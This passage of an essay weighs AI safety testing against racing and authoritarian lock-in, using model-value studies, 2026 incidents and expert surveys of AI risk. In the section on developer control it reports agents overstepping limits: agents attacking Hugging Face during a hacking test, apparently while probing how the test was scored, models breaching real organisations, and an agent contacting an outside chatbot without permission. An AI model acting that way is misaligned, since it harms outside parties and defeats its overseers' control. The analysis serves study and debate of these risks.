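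How the researchers asked also matters. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o but allowed it to answer that it had no preference, which it did every time. Without that option, unequal preferences appeared again. In other tests, trivial changes such as reversing the order of the answers often shifted a model's opinions by more than the typical difference between countries.

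These results are a good reason to distrust any single survey of a model's values, including the one that found American morals in Chinese models. But they don't show that the unequal preferences are harmless. An AI system that has to send the only available ambulance to one of two patients can't answer that it has no preference, although it could choose at random. The evidence of censorship is less open to this criticism, because Liu and colleagues observed which requests models refused and kept the wording of the requests almost the same.

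Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different companies' models become more alike as the models become more capable, perhaps because the companies train on much of the same text. If that continued, American and Chinese AI might end up with similar values by default, and it would matter less which country led. Suppose that authoritarian lock-in would reduce the future's value by half if the rulers chose the AI's values, but only by a tenth if the AI kept the values it had absorbed from shared training data. If the two cases are equally likely, d is 0.3. In the opening example, with a 30% chance of lock-in, the largest acceptable rise in the chance of catastrophe then falls from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points, so skipping the year of safety tests, which adds one point, is no longer worthwhile.

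But a ruler who wanted to lock in a set of values would train AI to hold them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. A government could do the same with its own doctrine, and an AI could obey a dictator even if it shared American views on matters such as divorce. If there is an 80% chance that the rulers would choose the values, the acceptable rise goes back up to 1.2 points. The first assumption therefore seems most reliable for the values that a state makes an effort to impose, which are also the ones it would be most likely to lock in.

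### Do developers control their systems?

It is also uncertain whether AI systems will obey instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had given them that target. An investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

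At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

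None of this shows that the agents had the goal of taking power from people. In the hacking tests, their developers had asked them to attack computers, and human mistakes made some of the harm possible. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September, as "low". That rating could be right even if the company's models sometimes exceed their instructions, because a model can disobey without being able to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and a low risk from one model is limited reassurance when later models will be more capable.

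The incidents are more worrying for a plan that depends on perfect obedience, as lock-in would, because the best-known developers can't yet keep agents within the limits of a test. But failures of control mostly raise p rather than lower L (see the section on lock-in).

The incidents may also change a government's estimate of how much risk it adds by skipping tests. Suppose its advisers think it equally likely that controlling AI is hard or manageable, and that skipping a year of tests would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if control is hard and by 0.2 points if it is manageable. They would then expect a rise of 1.1 points, which is below the earlier limit of 1.4. If they think incidents like these were 1.5 times as likely if control is hard as if it is manageable, they should raise the probability that it is hard to 60%, and the expected rise becomes about 1.3 points,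 still below the limit. If they think the incidents were three times as likely, the probability becomes 75% and the expected rise about 1.55 points, which is above the limit, so the government should keep the tests.

In the clearest example of what the tests are for, OpenAI found the problem with the shelved release before the public could use the model. A company that had skipped the tests might have found it afterwards. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so testing has to be secure as well as thorough.

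### Did competition make companies less careful?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the racing models predict, since in them a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is also fairly direct evidence that competition weakened a commitment to caution, at least on paper.

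Later that year, both companies did pause some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, after an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot without permission, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

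So the companies were willing to stop despite competition. But they stopped after things had gone wrong, when carrying on might have lost them customers or led to new laws. The first pauses also did little to weaken their competitive positions. Two weeks is about a fourteenth of the six- to seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimated American companies had over Chinese ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time, so neither gained much on the other. OpenAI's September pause, which had no fixed end, and its decision to shelve a finished model are better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI risked losing business to rivals that carried on.

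It is hard to tell how careful the companies would have been without competition. They might have paused for longer or tested their agents more securely from the start. But they might have had less reason to disclose their mistakes if customers had nowhere else to go.

### From companies to states

States may behave quite differently from companies. The US government refused to slow down in the same months that its leading companies were pausing. Enmity is probably also higher between states than between companies, since defeat could threaten a country's independence, while a company stands to lose profits. A pause by OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that the US or Chinese government would accept one.

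Unlike a company, a government can make every company in the country follow the same rule, so that none loses customers to a less careful domestic competitor. It can also pay for delays out of taxes and sign a treaty with the rival state. So although Anthropic's retreat from its promise shows how hard it is for one company to be careful alone, a state might not have the same difficulty.

The incidents are also poor evidence about which country's developers are more careful. These cases at American companies became public partly because the companies disclosed them and let outsiders investigate. A Chinese laboratory, or a secret government project in either country, could have had worse accidents without anyone outside knowing. Public chatbots are similarly poor evidence about the AI a state would use to keep power. A government could give its military systems goals and restrictions that no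 chatbot has, and researchers could not give those systems questionnaires.

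## Surveys and forecasts

The calculations so far have mostly used invented figures for p, q, L and d. Researchers have tried to improve on such figures by asking experts and forecasters what they expect. They have also asked longtermists which dangers deserve the most attention, and the American public whether AI companies should slow down.

### The chance of catastrophe

Surveys about AI risk cover several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Some combine extinction with disempowerment, a loss of control after which people can no longer decide their own future, though billions of them might live on in comfort. Others use the phrase "extremely bad outcome" and leave respondents to decide what counts. That could include a permanent human dictatorship, which belongs under L and d rather than p.

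AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed almost 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assumed in their model of racing lies between the two.

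The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, so the mean rose by about two points. If many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In the latest round, 51% gave a chance of 10% or more, just enough to bring the median to 10%.

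The question combines extinction with disempowerment, and the answers to a different question suggest that the distinction matters. According to the study as quoted by IFLScience, 41% to 51% of researchers in the 2023 round, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. Either some researchers don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad, or the wording affected their answers.

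Wording had an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will arrive. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of these answers must be badly wrong, and estimates of extinction risk may be no more reliable.

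Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because their employers now publish less. Some of these researchers are very worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But they gave these figures in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

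A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The experts aren't all AI researchers. In an earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's 277 experts included 60 economists and 97 people from policy think tanks.

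These forecasts could overestimate p, since an AI-designed disease that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe even if humanity recovered completely within a century. They could also underestimate p, since they would not count a misaligned AI that took power without killing anyone, although it might destroy most of the future's value.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights, so an event could qualify without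 threatening humanity's survival.

People who work on existential risk tend to give higher figures than other experts. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a higher median, between 40% and 60%. Both groups had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so their high estimates aren't surprising.

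Specialists still disagree greatly. At the 2026 summit, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, about as widely as in the 2021 survey that Karnofsky cited. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and forecasters with good records estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers.

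Disagreement about p changes the decision about safety tests less than one might expect. The table puts these groups' medians into the break-even formula for the opening example, with a 30% chance of lock-in and half of the future's value at stake. It treats each median as an estimate of p, although the groups answered questions about different events.

| Group | Median | Largest rise in p worth accepting |
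|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2% | 1.5 percentage points |
| AI researchers | 10% | 1.4 percentage points |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 10% | 1.4 percentage points |
| Existential security summit | 25% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Harvard audience | about 50% | 0.8 percentage points |

All but the Harvard audience could accept the one-point rise that the government's advisers expected from skipping the tests. Whether skipping them would add 0.2 points or 2 points matters far more, but hardly any of these surveys measure this. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison comes closest. Its median forecast is eight points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but a single government's decision would account for only part of that difference. Skipping tests could also make AI more dangerous without making progress much faster.

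### What longtermists would work on

A longtermist choosing between preventing extinction and improving the future has to consider how much good additional work on each would do, as well as how bad each danger is. In March 2025, the EA Forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week on this question. Voters rated how strongly they agreed that it is "better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The statement applied "on the margin", meaning to the next talented person or the next funder with no preference.

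Many voters who explained themselves in the *Discussion Thread* favoured preventing extinction because they doubted anyone could do much to improve the future in other ways. One thought improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Another worried about imposing today's values on later generations, since plans for the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now. A third pointed out that far more people would support preventing extinction than an ambitious plan to fill the universe with flourishing lives.

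On the other side, some voters thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because people will treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. If so, preventing extinction could do more harm than good. Others held person-affecting views, or thought more people already work on survival than on making survival worthwhile. One voter had come to believe that alignment is easy but governing AI is hard, so a government or company might use obedient AI to lock in a terrible future.

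The votes are hard to interpret because "our extinction" meant the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth. If misaligned AI killed every human and then settled the galaxy, that wouldn't count as extinction. One voter deliberately ignored this definition. Another followed the definition and disagreed with the statement partly for that reason, because he thought most work on AI risk was about who would control the future rather than whether there would be one. So two people who both wanted to prevent AI takeover could vote differently. An organiser suggested changing the definition so that a takeover by AI without moral value would count as extinction, but a voter replied that people would then disagree about which AIs have moral value.

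Hutchinson's 2026 account of longtermists' shift away from focusing on extinction relies on her own impressions and conversations, not on figures for jobs or grants. Besides the changes in AI and American politics described earlier, she lists influences that might have changed people's minds without giving them good reasons. For example, upheaval on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power at AI companies more vivid, and campaigning against concentrated power attracts allies who find extinction far-fetched. She ended up giving somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but worried that she was partly following fashion. One reader thought the movement had been unusually focused on extinction two or three years earlier, which would make the shift partly a return to older interests.

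In reply, MacAskill cited a survey from the February 2026 summit, in which he had asked attendees where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned AI. The effect of AI on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased by who chose to respond.

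The ranking also doesn't show that these people think tyranny is worse or more likely than AI takeover. MacAskill estimates that people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities put roughly 10 to 100 times as much effort into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. Someone who thought AI takeover was five times as important could still want the next person to work on concentration of power, because it is more neglected.

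In the larger survey at the same summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favoured giving fewer resources to work on misaligned AI. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos arguing for work on human takeovers. The organiser replied that attendees' votes had pushed many of those memos to the top, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Either way, MacAskill's poll and this survey drew on the same small group, so they aren't independent evidence.

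### Who would punish people forever?

National differences in values could affect d, especially if they changed the chance of a future worse than extinction. One online survey in several countries asked people whether they would create a system that makes those who deserve it suffer unbearable pain forever, and whether humanity should create hell if it didn't exist. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported such ideas, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Respondents counted as consistent on the hell question only if they also chose "forever" from 11 lengths of punishment and said that at least 1% of people deserved it.

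A reader doubted the data after finding a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of all people deserved eternal pain. One of the researchers explained that the table included nearly everyone who took part, about 2,980 people, many of whom hadn't paid attention. The main results covered only the 1,084 who passed attention and honesty checks. After similar filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents still thought that at least 10% did. The reader replied that if the Chinese respondents had been less careful overall, those who passed the checks might also be less reliable.

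Random clicking can't easily explain the results. Someone who chose at random would pick "forever" only about 9% of the time, and would then have to meet the other conditions. The researchers found that the share of consistent supporters stayed about the same without the attention checks. But a careless person who always chose the last option would pick "forever" every time. The gap between the countries is small. If each country had 200 respondents, a gap at least as large as the one between 12% and 17.5% would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the two populations had the same views.

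Even if the gap is real, it is weaker evidence about d than the form of government is. In a democracy, a policy with 12% or 18% support will usually lose, but a dictator picked at random from the population would have a 12% or 18% chance of supporting it. Rulers aren't chosen at random, though, and many people who agree with a cruel statement in a survey would never act on it.

### Safety or winning the race?

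Americans generally say they care more about keeping AI under control than about competing with other countries. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The poll had 2,140 respondents. About 81% thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 45% thought it highly important to compete with other countries, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. Among Republicans, the figures were 82% for control and 63% for competition.

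Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. At least 26% of all respondents, and 45% of Republicans, must have rated both goals as highly important. The choice would be hardest for these people, and the poll can't show which goal they would give up.

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, also in September, asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% preferred a pause to reduce the risks and 31% preferred to continue. Among Trump voters, 44% were for a pause and 40% against. The poll doesn't show how many would still want a pause if it meant that China took the lead. Some of those who wanted to continue might also have accepted a slower pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

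In the Politico poll, 63% also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. But "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The poll also began the day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, when people had just heard a great deal about the dangers. The public isn't always more pessimistic than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. The median member of the public put it at 35%.

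National security professionals have answered a question much closer to the longtermist's. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The respondents included retired senior officers and former under secretaries, who may know more than most people about the consequences of losing a lead. The result doesn't show that most of them want to stop, because someone whose estimate is exactly at their limit can still favour continuing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

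### Which quantities have usable estimates?

Only one of the four quantities, p, has usable estimates. Most median estimates for broadly defined AI catastrophes lie between 2% and 25%. Experts have said much less about how much a particular policy would raise the risk.

Estimates of q, the chance that a liberal state leads, are mostly indirect. For *Welcome to 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked strategists and forecasters in autumn 2025 which country would be the world's dominant power in 2036. Only 7% chose the United States and 4% chose China. These figures are shares of respondents rather than probabilities, and a country can lead in AI without dominating the world. The United States therefore shouldn't be given a 64% chance of leading in AI just because it received 64% of the responses that named either country.

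The evidence on whether a liberal state would stay liberal is slightly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. If all eight are equally likely to do so, the chance for the United States is at least 6%, plus the chance that it is the only one to change. This is compatible with the 20% assumed in an earlier example but provides little support for it.

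Almost no usable estimates of L exist. MacAskill's estimates of how much this century will settle are one person's judgement, and they cover much more than the leading state's values. Forecasters could estimate how likely a particular authoritarian government is to remain in power until 2050, and later check who was right. Those forecasts would help estimate b, the yearly chance that a government falls before lock-in, but would not show whether machines could keep its values in place for a million years.

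The evidence on d is even weaker. The survey on eternal punishment is relevant only to the chance of an extremely cruel future, which is a small part of d, and it measures only what ordinary people say they would support. Two forecasters could agree about everything an authoritarian government would do with its power and still give very different values for d, because they disagree about how much freedom matters.
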